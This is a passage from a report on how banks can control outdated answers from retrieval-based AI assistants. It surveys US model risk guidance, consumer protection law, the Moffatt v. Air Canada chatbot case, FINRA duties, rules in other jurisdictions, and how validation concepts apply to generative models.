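Many firms use vendor-hosted models, and the vendor may return only text. A firm that receives only text can still use a versioned corpus, systems of record, instructions, the two-answer comparison and refusals by software. Context-aware decoding needs the scores of all likely fragments at every step and control over which one comes next, so an interface that only reports a few probabilities afterwards isn't enough. FIDES also needs the model's internal states, and the detector by Ye and colleagues needs a model that accepts a trained soft prompt. These methods are realistic mainly for firms that run their own open-weight models.

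| Control | Conflict it addresses | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned corpus with date filter | Between documents | Verified dates for each clause, and an as-of date | Trained knowledge, undated files and late loading |
| Source and dates shown | Both kinds, partly | The same version records | Users who don't check, and models that ignore the dates |
| System of record | Between old documents and live values | A connection, and the right account, product and period | Failed queries, restated figures and models that alter the value |
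| Instruction to prefer documents | With trained knowledge | Control of the prompt | Outdated documents and conflicts between documents |
| Faithfulness training | Both kinds, if the training covers both | Parameters or a vendor's training service, and verified examples | Outdated documents, weaker refusals and repeat training for each new model |
| Context-aware decoding | With trained knowledge | Scores at every step and two runs of the model | Outdated documents, conflicts between documents and harm when sources agree |
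| FIDES | With trained knowledge | Scores, internal states and two runs of the model | Outdated documents and conflicts between documents |
| Conflict detection with disclosure | With trained knowledge, or between documents if the software compares them | Two answers from any model, or a trained detector | Which side is right |
| Refusal | Either kind, when the records can't settle it | A software rule for missing documents and failed queries | Needless refusals, and outdated documents that the records list as current |

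## What US bank supervisors ask for

Neither of the two main federal documents on the subject requires a bank to adopt any of these controls. SR 26-2, the guidance that replaced SR 11-7, excludes generative models. A newer framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that supervises national banks, is written for examiners. But banks must still operate safely and obey the law, and examiners already ask about their AI.

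Suppose the compliance officer asks the assistant which model risk guidance covers the assistant itself. The answer "SR 11-7" is outdated, but "SR 26-2" is also wrong, because the letter's third footnote excludes generative AI. Software that splits the letter into passages could easily separate that footnote from the definition it qualifies, so the model might never be given the exclusion.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

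In their joint 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the OCC traced model risk to errors in models and misuse of sound ones. They expected banks to validate models, review each one at least once a year, and have them challenged by people with the competence and influence to force changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

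On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a single text that has three reference numbers.

| Agency | Old guidance | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
| OCC | Bulletin 2011-12 | Bulletin 2026-13 |
| FDIC | FIL-22-2017 | FIL-15-2026 |

If a bank's document library marks only SR 11-7 as superseded, the OCC and FDIC copies of the same guidance, which have their own numbers, still look current. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a handbook booklet on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems. A bank that records the April release as one event should therefore link it to all of these documents.

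In 2025, before SR 26-2, the OCC told community banks that its guidance didn't require them to validate models every year. SR 26-2 sets no validation interval for any bank. The timing depends on factors such as the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes.

### Which models the guidance covers

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and rule-based software that isn't based on such theories. The 2011 definition was broader because it didn't include the word "complex" and also covered mathematical theories.

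Both definitions fit a credit score much better than a paragraph about a bank's policies. A language model calculates probabilities for fragments of text, but an employee who asks it a question receives words rather than an estimate. Banks could reasonably have disagreed about whether a policy assistant was a model even before the agencies added the footnote.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but this isn't a strict cutoff. The guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or whose activities go beyond traditional community banking.

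### How much scrutiny a model needs

The amount of scrutiny depends largely on a model's **materiality**, which combines its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can sometimes measure it, for example by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgment, and the agencies generally consider models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements riskier than other models. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

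Overall model risk depends on both materiality and **inherent risk**, which comes from the model's complexity, assumptions and data. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies add that even an accurate model can carry high risk if staff misuse it.

A bank could apply the same reasoning to its assistants, although the guidance doesn't cover them. The compliance officer's assistant has no portfolio to measure, but its purpose is sensitive because it helps the bank follow its regulators' guidance. The number of customers who ask the savings chatbot about rates would be a rough measure of exposure.

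The agencies also advise banks to assess risk in aggregate, since several models can depend on the same data. For example, if a bank's branch, call-center and compliance document assistants all search one library, a single outdated policy can produce the same wrong answer in all three. Reviewers who assess each tool separately could mistake this for three small problems.

**Effective challenge** means critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organization to get a model changed. The agencies judge validation by its rigor and effectiveness, so having a separate department isn't enough. For outdated answers, the relevant expert may be a lawyer or product manager who knows when the rules or rates changed, since a data scientist may not notice that a fluent answer is a year out of date.

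**Validation** has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. Where theory is hard to evaluate, a bank can compare the model with others or use measures that help explain its output.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened in the world. A bank might compare predicted loan defaults with actual ones.
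- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, markets or the relevance of its data change.

Some of these parts fit generative models better than others, but they still give a validator a useful starting point. If an urgent business need requires using a model before its validation is complete, the agencies suggest telling affected staff about the model's limitations and adding controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

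### Footnote 3

In the footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." (Agentic AI can take actions, such as starting a payment, as well as write text.) They write that a bank's risk management and governance practices "should guide" the choice of controls for any tool, process or system the guidance doesn't cover. They also confirm that the guidance's principles apply to traditional models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

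The third sentence shows that the agencies still expect a bank to choose appropriate controls for a generative assistant, even though the guidance excludes such tools. The same sentence also applies to everything else outside the guidance, including simple spreadsheets, so it doesn't indicate how strict the controls for a language model should be.

The footnote is also awkward to apply to RAG, because an assistant is made of several parts. This is one plausible reading:

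| Part | Within SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes the answer | No | It is generative AI |
| Embedding model that compares the question with passages | Perhaps | It isn't generative, but a similarity score is hardly an estimate in the usual sense |
| Filter that removes expired documents | No | It is rule-based software |
| Credit score that the assistant quotes from another system | Yes | It comes from a traditional statistical model |

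A sensible bank would write one policy for the whole assistant and borrow whatever it finds useful from SR 26-2. The customer sees only the final reply, and an outdated rate can come from any of several parts of the assistant, so it would make little sense to validate the search step under the guidance and ignore the model that writes the answer.

### What can still bring supervisory action

The agencies state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies' 2021 regulations on the role of supervisory guidance, which the first footnote cites, already barred examiners from criticizing a bank merely for failing to comply with guidance.

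Under an exception in the same footnote, supervisors can still act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can't object to a bank skipping outcomes analysis just because SR 26-2 describes it, but could object if the bank's weak controls led it to break the law or put it at serious risk.

In a joint rule, the OCC and FDIC have since changed what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice. According to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*, examiners must use objective facts and explain the basis for such a finding. The same applies to a "matter requiring attention", which is a formal notice that a bank must fix a problem. The materiality threshold falls as risk rises. The rule applies to institutions supervised by those two agencies, so a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve can't assume the same definition governs its examinations.

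One outdated savings rate in a chatbot reply would probably not meet this standard. The case would be stronger if thousands of customers received the old rate for weeks and the bank knew but didn't fix it. Consumer law might apply to even a single wrong answer, regardless of the bank's model risk policy.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54). US federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence" (SI) to mean all artificial intelligence since an executive order of September 2026, so the bulletin's framework covers ordinary assistants as well as the most advanced models. The OCC lists customer service and risk management among the relevant activities, which would include the savings chatbot and the compliance assistant. The OCC explains in a footnote that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems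 because the April guidance already deals with other AI. It discloses that it used SI to help prepare the document and that a human reviewed and approved it.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the framework creates no supervisory expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework may still influence banks in practice. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such documents, although they aren't legally binding. A bank that knows which topics its examiner will consider also has good reason to prepare answers to them.

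The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. A wrong rate in a chatbot reply is therefore an operational or compliance risk that SI may have made more likely. Banks also don't have to define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk the board is willing to accept) for SI.

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with technical sophistication mattering less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By this logic, a small chatbot that quotes rates to the public may need tighter controls than a powerful research assistant whose answers an analyst always checks.

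The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. The examples in the last column are for the savings chatbot and don't come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it quote a rate, or only link to the rate sheet? |
| Risk | What happens if its output is unfit for purpose | How many customers could act on an old rate? |
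| Control | How the bank prevents inappropriate or unsafe actions | Does a date filter remove expired rate sheets? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Who notices if a new sheet loads late? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Can it turn off rate answers and find the affected customers? |
| Assurance | Whether controls continue to work | Does it repeat the tests after a model change? |

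### Models that change after approval

A bank that uses a hosted model may approve one version and receive another a few months later. The new version could have a later training cutoff, or could follow documents more or less closely than the approved one. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes several components of the OCC's framework that address such changes.

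The OCC considers certain established **model risk management** principles potentially useful in developing, validating and monitoring SI. But a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of that work to factors such as the consequences of a failure, how quickly the system changes, whether it can give different answers to the same question, and how much it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. For the savings chatbot, this could mean a full validation at launch and a short set of conflict tests after each vendor update, without waiting for an annual review.

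**Data governance** may cover data quality, lineage (the record of where data came from and how it changed), access and retention throughout a system's life. The OCC includes data that the system creates, such as prompts, outputs, logs and embeddings. A RAG index is built from embeddings, so a bank could reasonably record which version of a document each embedding represents. When the bank replaces a rate sheet, it could use those records to check whether the old passages are still in the index.

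The framework's approach to performance monitoring suits outdated answers well because a bank may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. If an assistant answers 10,000 questions a week and only 50 involve a rule that has just changed, it could get all 50 wrong and still be 99.5% accurate. A separate score for recently changed facts would reveal the failure.

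The amount, frequency and independence of a bank's testing may depend on how material the use is. The OCC also suggests that a bank may document a system's purpose and limits before deployment and again after a material change. A bank should decide in advance which vendor updates count as material. A new model clearly does, but the experiments on prompts suggest that a small edit to the instructions can also change which source a model follows.

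None of this is a specific test for outdated knowledge. SR 26-2 doesn't mention retrieval, grounding (tying an answer to a source document) or outdated information. Its closest advice is to monitor changes in "data relevance". Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's model risk, data governance and monitoring components mentions embeddings but none of those three topics. The summary may leave out details, so a validator should search the OCC's framework itself, including its lexicon, before telling a board that it doesn't cover these topics.

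### Vendors and third parties

SR 26-2 advises banks to validate vendor models too, either themselves or through an outside party. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, monitor the model, analyze its outcomes, and document and evaluate any customization.

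These expectations don't formally apply to a hosted language model, because it is generative, but they are still a reasonable list of what to ask a vendor for. A bank is unlikely to receive the training text, but it can ask for the training cutoff, notice before a model changes, and enough time to repeat its tests on the new version. It can also ask to stay on a fixed version, although vendors eventually retire old models.

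Federal guidance on third-party relationships is separate from the guidance on model risk. The agencies issued the current interagency version in 2023. It covers the whole relationship, from planning and due diligence through the contract and monitoring to termination. The bank remains responsible for activities it gives to a vendor, so the contract is a natural place to include a right to advance notice of model changes.

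The agencies have also proposed new third-party guidance. A bank should label this document "proposed" in its policy library and keep it out of answers about current expectations, even though it is newer than the 2023 version.

### The promised request for information

In April the OCC wrote that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". Agencies use such requests to collect comments from banks and the public before deciding what to do. This one would cover model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

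It is unclear whether the agencies have issued the request. Neither Schroeder nor Newsroom America mentions it in their November reports on the OCC framework, but both reports are short, so this is only weak evidence that it hasn't been issued. A bank that wants to comment can check the Federal Register, where agencies publish these requests. An assistant whose library holds only the April bulletin would keep answering that the request is coming soon.

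### State examiners

State supervisors published material before the OCC did. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI framework to help state examiners assess the use and risks of AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial institutions, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the framework contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk.

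State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, and most state-chartered banks are far below the $30 billion mark in SR 26-2. The OCC framework doesn't apply to them either, because the OCC supervises federally chartered institutions. The state material may therefore be the most relevant of the three documents for many small banks. The other two documents also don't cover state-licensed nonbanks, which can include mortgage lenders and money transmitters.

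The state framework uses "artificial intelligence", while the OCC uses "Super Intelligence". A keyword search for either term could miss the other document, so a bank that operates under both should add both terms to its library's labels.

### Sensible flexibility or a gap in supervision?

The American Bankers Association, the banks' main trade group, welcomed the April guidance because it leaves room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article supports part of that view. SR 11-7 was designed for statistical models, and applying it rigidly to language models had created uncertainty that slowed careful projects. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has also argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026).

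This flexibility makes practical sense. Detailed instructions for testing a language model can become outdated within a year, and the fixed review cycle in SR 11-7 suited models that changed more slowly. A bank also shouldn't have to validate a low-risk drafting tool the way it validates a model that sets capital requirements.

According to the same American Banker article, removing a framework without replacing it is risky because examiners will still ask how a bank controls its models. In *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026), Tolomia reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve already ask about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations. A bank may therefore face questions without knowing which answers would satisfy the examiner. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), Stanley accepts that fast progress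 makes definitive guidance impractical but argues that banks still have to deal with the risks.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 is a rule under the Congressional Review Act, but this doesn't show that supervisors could penalize a bank for departing from it. The Act requires agencies to submit rules to Congress, and it defines a rule broadly enough to include many non-binding policy statements. American Banker's use of the finding as a warning about guidance that is binding in practice is therefore one of its weaker arguments. Schroeder's observation that banks comply closely anyway is better evidence of the pressure they feel.

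Rapid change, the agencies' stated reason for the exclusion, is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests. But it does little to justify leaving out general principles that don't depend on the technology, such as finding a system's limitations before relying on it. The OCC seems to have moved towards this view by November, when it told examiners that some model risk principles may be useful for SI. Harker (2026) made a similar argument in September in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, writing that examiners already have some tools to check that these systems operate safely.

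The size of the gap will depend on how examiners use the new material. If they ask for evidence about the consequences of wrong answers, banks will have a reason to test for outdated answers. If they mainly ask for policies and inventories, a bank could pass its examination with an assistant that still cites SR 11-7. SR 11-7 never contained a test for outdated answers, so the exclusion didn't remove one. A bank could have followed the 2011 guidance carefully and measured its assistant's average accuracy without ever asking it about a rule that had just changed.

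## Other duties that apply to an outdated answer

A bank can break the law by quoting an old savings rate even if its chatbot doesn't count as a model. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but laws on misleading statements, disclosures and business records apply to what a firm tells people, whatever software it uses.

### US consumer protection law

Two federal laws, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act and the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, prohibit deceptive practices in consumer finance. Regulators consider a statement deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead consumers, their understanding of it is reasonable in the circumstances, and it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

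A chatbot that quotes 4.10% when the bank pays 3.60% could easily meet all three parts of the test. The figure is wrong, a customer has no reason to doubt it, and people choose savings accounts largely by their rates. The test doesn't require intent, and it doesn't matter whether the old rate came from the model's training, an old rate sheet in the corpus or a poor search.

Regulation DD, which implements the Truth in Savings Act, sets more specific rules for deposit rates, including something close to an as-of date requirement. When a customer asks for written account disclosures, the bank may quote a rate it offered within the past seven calendar days, as long as it states the date the rate was accurate and gives a phone number for the current one. An advertisement that quotes a yield must state how long the bank will offer it or the date it was accurate.

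On 5 December the 4.10% rate is 95 days out of date, so the seven-day allowance doesn't cover it. An assistant that starts every answer with today's date could make the error worse, because "As of 5 December 2026, the rate is 4.10%" is a more definite false statement than "the rate is 4.10%". The date in the answer should come from the rate sheet's record.

Regulation DD also requires advertisements to state a deposit rate as an annual percentage yield, which includes compounding. If 3.60% is a plain interest rate and the bank compounds it monthly, the yield is

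$$\left(1+\frac{0.036}{12}\right)^{12}-1\approx 3.66\%.$$

A chatbot could therefore find the current sheet and still quote the wrong one of its two numbers.

It is less clear whether a chatbot's reply is an advertisement. The regulation's official commentary excludes in-person conversations about the terms of a specific account, and a reply to one customer resembles such a conversation. But a public website's chatbot that promotes the account to anyone who asks is closer to a web page. A cautious bank would include the yield and the sheet's date in every answer about rates, which takes little effort.

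Regulation Z limits loan advertisements to terms that the lender offers or will offer. Advertising an expired mortgage rate would break this rule even if the lender had honored the rate a week earlier.

The bank might argue that the customer saw the correct rate in the account documents before depositing any money. That disclosure could reduce the harm, but the Federal Trade Commission has long held that accurate fine print doesn't necessarily cure a misleading claim. These laws make the bank responsible for the answer but let it choose how to get the answer right, and none of them requires it to test for knowledge conflicts.

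### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers can also bring claims themselves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, Canada, ordered the airline to pay a customer after its chatbot contradicted its web page.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for flights, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and it linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. The policy on that page did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week of the first purchase. The airline refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

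The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation and found all five of the required elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and it must have made the statement negligently. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. The tribunal found that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

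The second argument matters more for banks because many assistants attach a link to the source of each answer. A savings chatbot that quotes 4.10% above a link to the current rate sheet, which lists 3.60%, would be in nearly the same position as Air Canada's chatbot, so the bank shouldn't count on the link as a defense.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Its calculation contains two C$10 errors, and the prices and taxes it lists give damages of C$670.88.) A savings error would usually cost a customer less. The difference between 4.10% and 3.60% on $10,000 is about $50 a year, and the customer might not recover all of it. Damages for negligent misrepresentation aim to put people where they would have been without the false statement, so the loss depends partly on whether the customer would have found a better rate elsewhere. The bigger risk for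 a bank is that thousands of customers receive the same answer.

The decision has limited legal weight. The tribunal isn't a court, as Business Law Today points out, and it handles small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' responsibility for pre-programmed tools. The decision doesn't bind US courts, and the tribunal had no reason to consider banking rules, deposit contracts or required rate disclosures.

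The Air Canada case also provides no evidence about knowledge conflicts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the error could have come from an old policy page, a badly written script or something else. The exchange took place on 11 November 2022, almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is fairly likely that the chatbot was scripted.

Two parts of Air Canada's defense failed for lack of evidence, so a better-prepared bank might do better. The airline relied on its contract terms but didn't supply the relevant text. The tribunal also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it didn't describe what reasonable care would have involved. A bank with dated rate records, test results and logs could at least argue that it had been careful. Its position would be weak if those records showed that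 it knew about the error and left the chatbot running.

### Broker-dealers

US brokerage firms have further duties under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator. Many banking groups include a brokerage firm, so these duties could apply to some uses of a group's assistant but not others.

FINRA published its latest annual oversight report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). In the report, FINRA warns that AI agents can compound hallucinations and that the difficulty of auditing them can add to the risk. It suggests detailed activity logs, narrow access to other systems and clear authority to shut an agent down.

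The previous edition, FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025), explains how existing rules apply to generative AI. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so they cover generative AI the same way as any other tool. Its members most often use generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them, and this is also the use in which an outdated document can do the most damage. The report creates no new rules but indicates what examiners will look at, as GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity* notes.

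**Communications.** FINRA Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and it prohibits false or misleading statements. If a brokerage chatbot quotes a fund's fee from last year's prospectus, the firm may have broken that rule even though the fee was once correct. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* advises firms to supervise and archive chatbot conversations as they do other communications.

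How a firm must supervise a reply depends partly on how many people receive it. A written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, which doesn't normally need approval in advance. A message to more than 25 is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor usually has to approve before use. Chatbot replies are hard to classify because each one goes to a single person, but hundreds of people may receive nearly the same text. The ban on misleading statements applies to both categories.

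**Supervision.** FINRA Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The firm has to supervise its assistant. If it also uses an assistant to supervise its staff, FINRA suggests that its procedures consider the AI model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

A compliance assistant could give a broker the wrong rule on taking a second job. In 2025 FINRA proposed Rule 3290 to streamline the requirements on outside business activities and private securities transactions in Rules 3270 and 3280. FINRA's board approved a revised version in July 2025, but the SEC still had to approve it. In December 2025 FINRA reminded firms that the old rules would apply until the change took effect. An assistant that always used the newest document would have given the proposed rule before it applied. Once the new rule is in effect, an assistant that relies on the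 December reminder will give rules that no longer apply.

The 2026 edition comes close to describing this report's subject. FINRA says firms "may want to consider" biased or incorrect output caused by poor data, "including outdated training data leading to concept drifts". Concept drift means that the relationship a model learned between inputs and correct answers no longer holds. FINRA also mentions misinterpretations of rules and policies. But it doesn't discuss conflicts between old training data and current documents, and its advice to test for accuracy and reliability doesn't include a test for them.

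SEC and FINRA rules require broker-dealers to keep business-related communications, including chat messages, and the SEC's general retention period is three years. A saved reply shows that a customer was told the wrong fee. To find out why, the firm would also need to know which passages the software retrieved, which versions of the documents they came from and which model wrote the answer.

FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. It also lists an inventory of vendors' software, including version numbers, as an effective practice. Retrieved passages are part of the model's input, but some software logs only what the user typed. A firm should check whether its logs include these passages before it needs them for a complaint.

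### Rules in other jurisdictions

Countries are diverging in their approaches to AI risk, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). This affects any bank that uses one assistant in several countries, because a generative model outside the US guidance may be covered elsewhere.

#### United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, set out its expectations on model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so many smaller banks are outside its scope.

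SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than SR 26-2 does. Under SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative as well as quantitative, so a written answer could count as model output, although the definition wasn't designed around language models. The PRA expects firms to use suitable data, monitor performance and review changes to models. These expectations aren't rules, but supervisors can refer to them when judging how well a firm manages its risks.

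The more important UK rule for the savings customer is the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which is binding. It requires firms to communicate in a way that lets retail customers make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. An answer that quotes an expired rate would be hard to reconcile with that duty, even if the bank had validated the chatbot.

#### Canada

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its new Guideline E-23 in September 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 May 2027. Until then, an older E-23 for deposit-taking institutions remains in place.

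The new version covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods, which is broad enough to cover generative models. It sets expectations for each stage of a model's life, from design to retirement. Under the guideline, institutions should use suitable, up-to-date data, monitor models after launch, and manage changes to them. A bank could reasonably apply the expectation of up-to-date data to its document library, but the guideline doesn't require testing how a model responds when its trained knowledge conflicts with a document.

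#### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and AI agents, both of which SR 26-2 excludes.

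Under the guidelines, institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities by 7 October 2028.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations as clear accountability, risk management throughout an AI system's life, management of third-party risks, and measures proportionate to the risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them. A bank therefore couldn't blame a model vendor for an outdated answer, much as Air Canada couldn't blame its chatbot. MAS guidelines don't carry penalties of their own, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's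 risk.

Older summaries of the guidelines may be out of date. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), for example, describes the November 2025 draft.

#### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's two main financial regulators have issued circulars on generative AI. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's circular of August 2024 covers banks' use of generative AI with customers and builds on consumer protection principles from 2019. The Authority expects banks to keep people involved in decisions during early deployment, tell customers that they are using generative AI, and explain its limitations.

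The Securities and Futures Commission's circular of November 2024 applies to licensed firms, such as brokers and asset managers, and took effect immediately. It covers language models from outside vendors as well as those that firms build themselves. The commission expects firms to validate a model before use and to review and monitor it afterwards.

The Commission treats investment advice, recommendations and research as high-risk uses. For these, a person should check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, and the firm should test whether different wordings of a prompt change the answer. This test might reveal that a model has learned both an old rule and its replacement. But it checks for consistency, so a model that gives the same outdated answer to every wording would pass.

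Both circulars set regulatory expectations but don't create new offenses. A firm that ignored them could still struggle to show that it met its binding duties to customers.

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties depend on what a system is for. Its high-risk uses include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. A language model that scores loan applicants would be covered, but quoting savings rates would not in itself make a chatbot high-risk.

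An assistant that tells a loan officer the bank's current lending criteria is probably outside the credit category. If it also applies those criteria to a named applicant and recommends a decision, it may fall within that category. An outdated criterion would then affect a decision that the Act treats as high-risk.

The credit-scoring duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed them to 2 December 2027.

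Once the duties apply, the data used to train and test these systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative for their purpose. Providers must design the systems to keep logs and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, and must monitor them after release. A bank that uses a high-risk system must monitor it too. A substantial change can require a new assessment of the system's compliance. An old credit policy in the input could cause problems under several of these duties, but none of them specifically requires testing for knowledge conflicts.

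| Rules | Generative models covered? | Binding? | Start date | Data, changes and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, SS1/23 | They can fit the definition | No, supervisory expectations | 17 May 2024 | Suitable data, monitoring and review of changes |
| Canada, new Guideline E-23 | Yes, through its broad definition | No, supervisory expectations | 1 May 2027 | Up-to-date data, monitoring and management of changes |
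| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | Yes, expressly | No, supervisory expectations | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | Controls throughout the system's life |
| Hong Kong, 2024 circulars | Yes, they are the subject | No, regulatory expectations | August and November 2024 | Validation, monitoring and human checks, mainly in the securities circular |
| EU, AI Act duties for credit scoring | Yes, if they score individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Relevant data, logs, monitoring and reassessment after substantial changes |

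## Where the validation concepts fit generative models and where they do not

None of these laws and guidelines contains a test for knowledge conflicts, so a validator who reviews the compliance assistant or the savings chatbot has to design one. The obvious starting point is model risk management (MRM), which the bank's staff already know. Some of its concepts fit generative models better than others, because banks developed them for models that produce numbers.

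### Conceptual soundness

A review of conceptual soundness examines a model's design and assumptions. The central assumption of a RAG assistant is that its answer will follow the supplied document when the document disagrees with what the model learned in training. If that assumption is false, an answer may be out of date even when every document in the library is correctly dated.

In a traditional credit model, the validator can often read such assumptions directly. A logistic regression has one coefficient for each input, which shows how much a heavier debt burden raises the predicted chance of default. A language model has billions of parameters, and no single one shows how much weight the model gives a rate sheet relative to what it learned in training. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, also call it "virtually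 impossible" to test the integrity of the training data behind these models.

But the validator can test the assumption from outside. They can give the savings chatbot a rate sheet with an invented rate, such as 3.15%, and see whether it answers 3.15%. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention a similar method called out-of-time testing, which uses data from a different period than the data used to build the model. For a language model, the equivalent is to ask about a fact that changed after the training cutoff.

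Such tests give evidence only about the facts and wordings the validator tried. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) notes that people can express one task in several ways, which makes exhaustive validation infeasible. Nobody can test every input to a credit model either, but its output often changes gradually, so a few test points indicate how it behaves between them. A language model, however, can switch from the new answer to the old one after a small change in wording.

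The validator should also ask whether the savings chatbot needs a language model to write the rate. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend comparing a generative model with a simpler method to see whether the extra complexity is justified. Here, the simpler method is a database query and a fixed sentence, which has no trained knowledge to conflict with the current rate. Comparing one language model with another is less informative, because two models trained on the same fifteen years of text about SR 11-7 will probably both cite the wrong letter.

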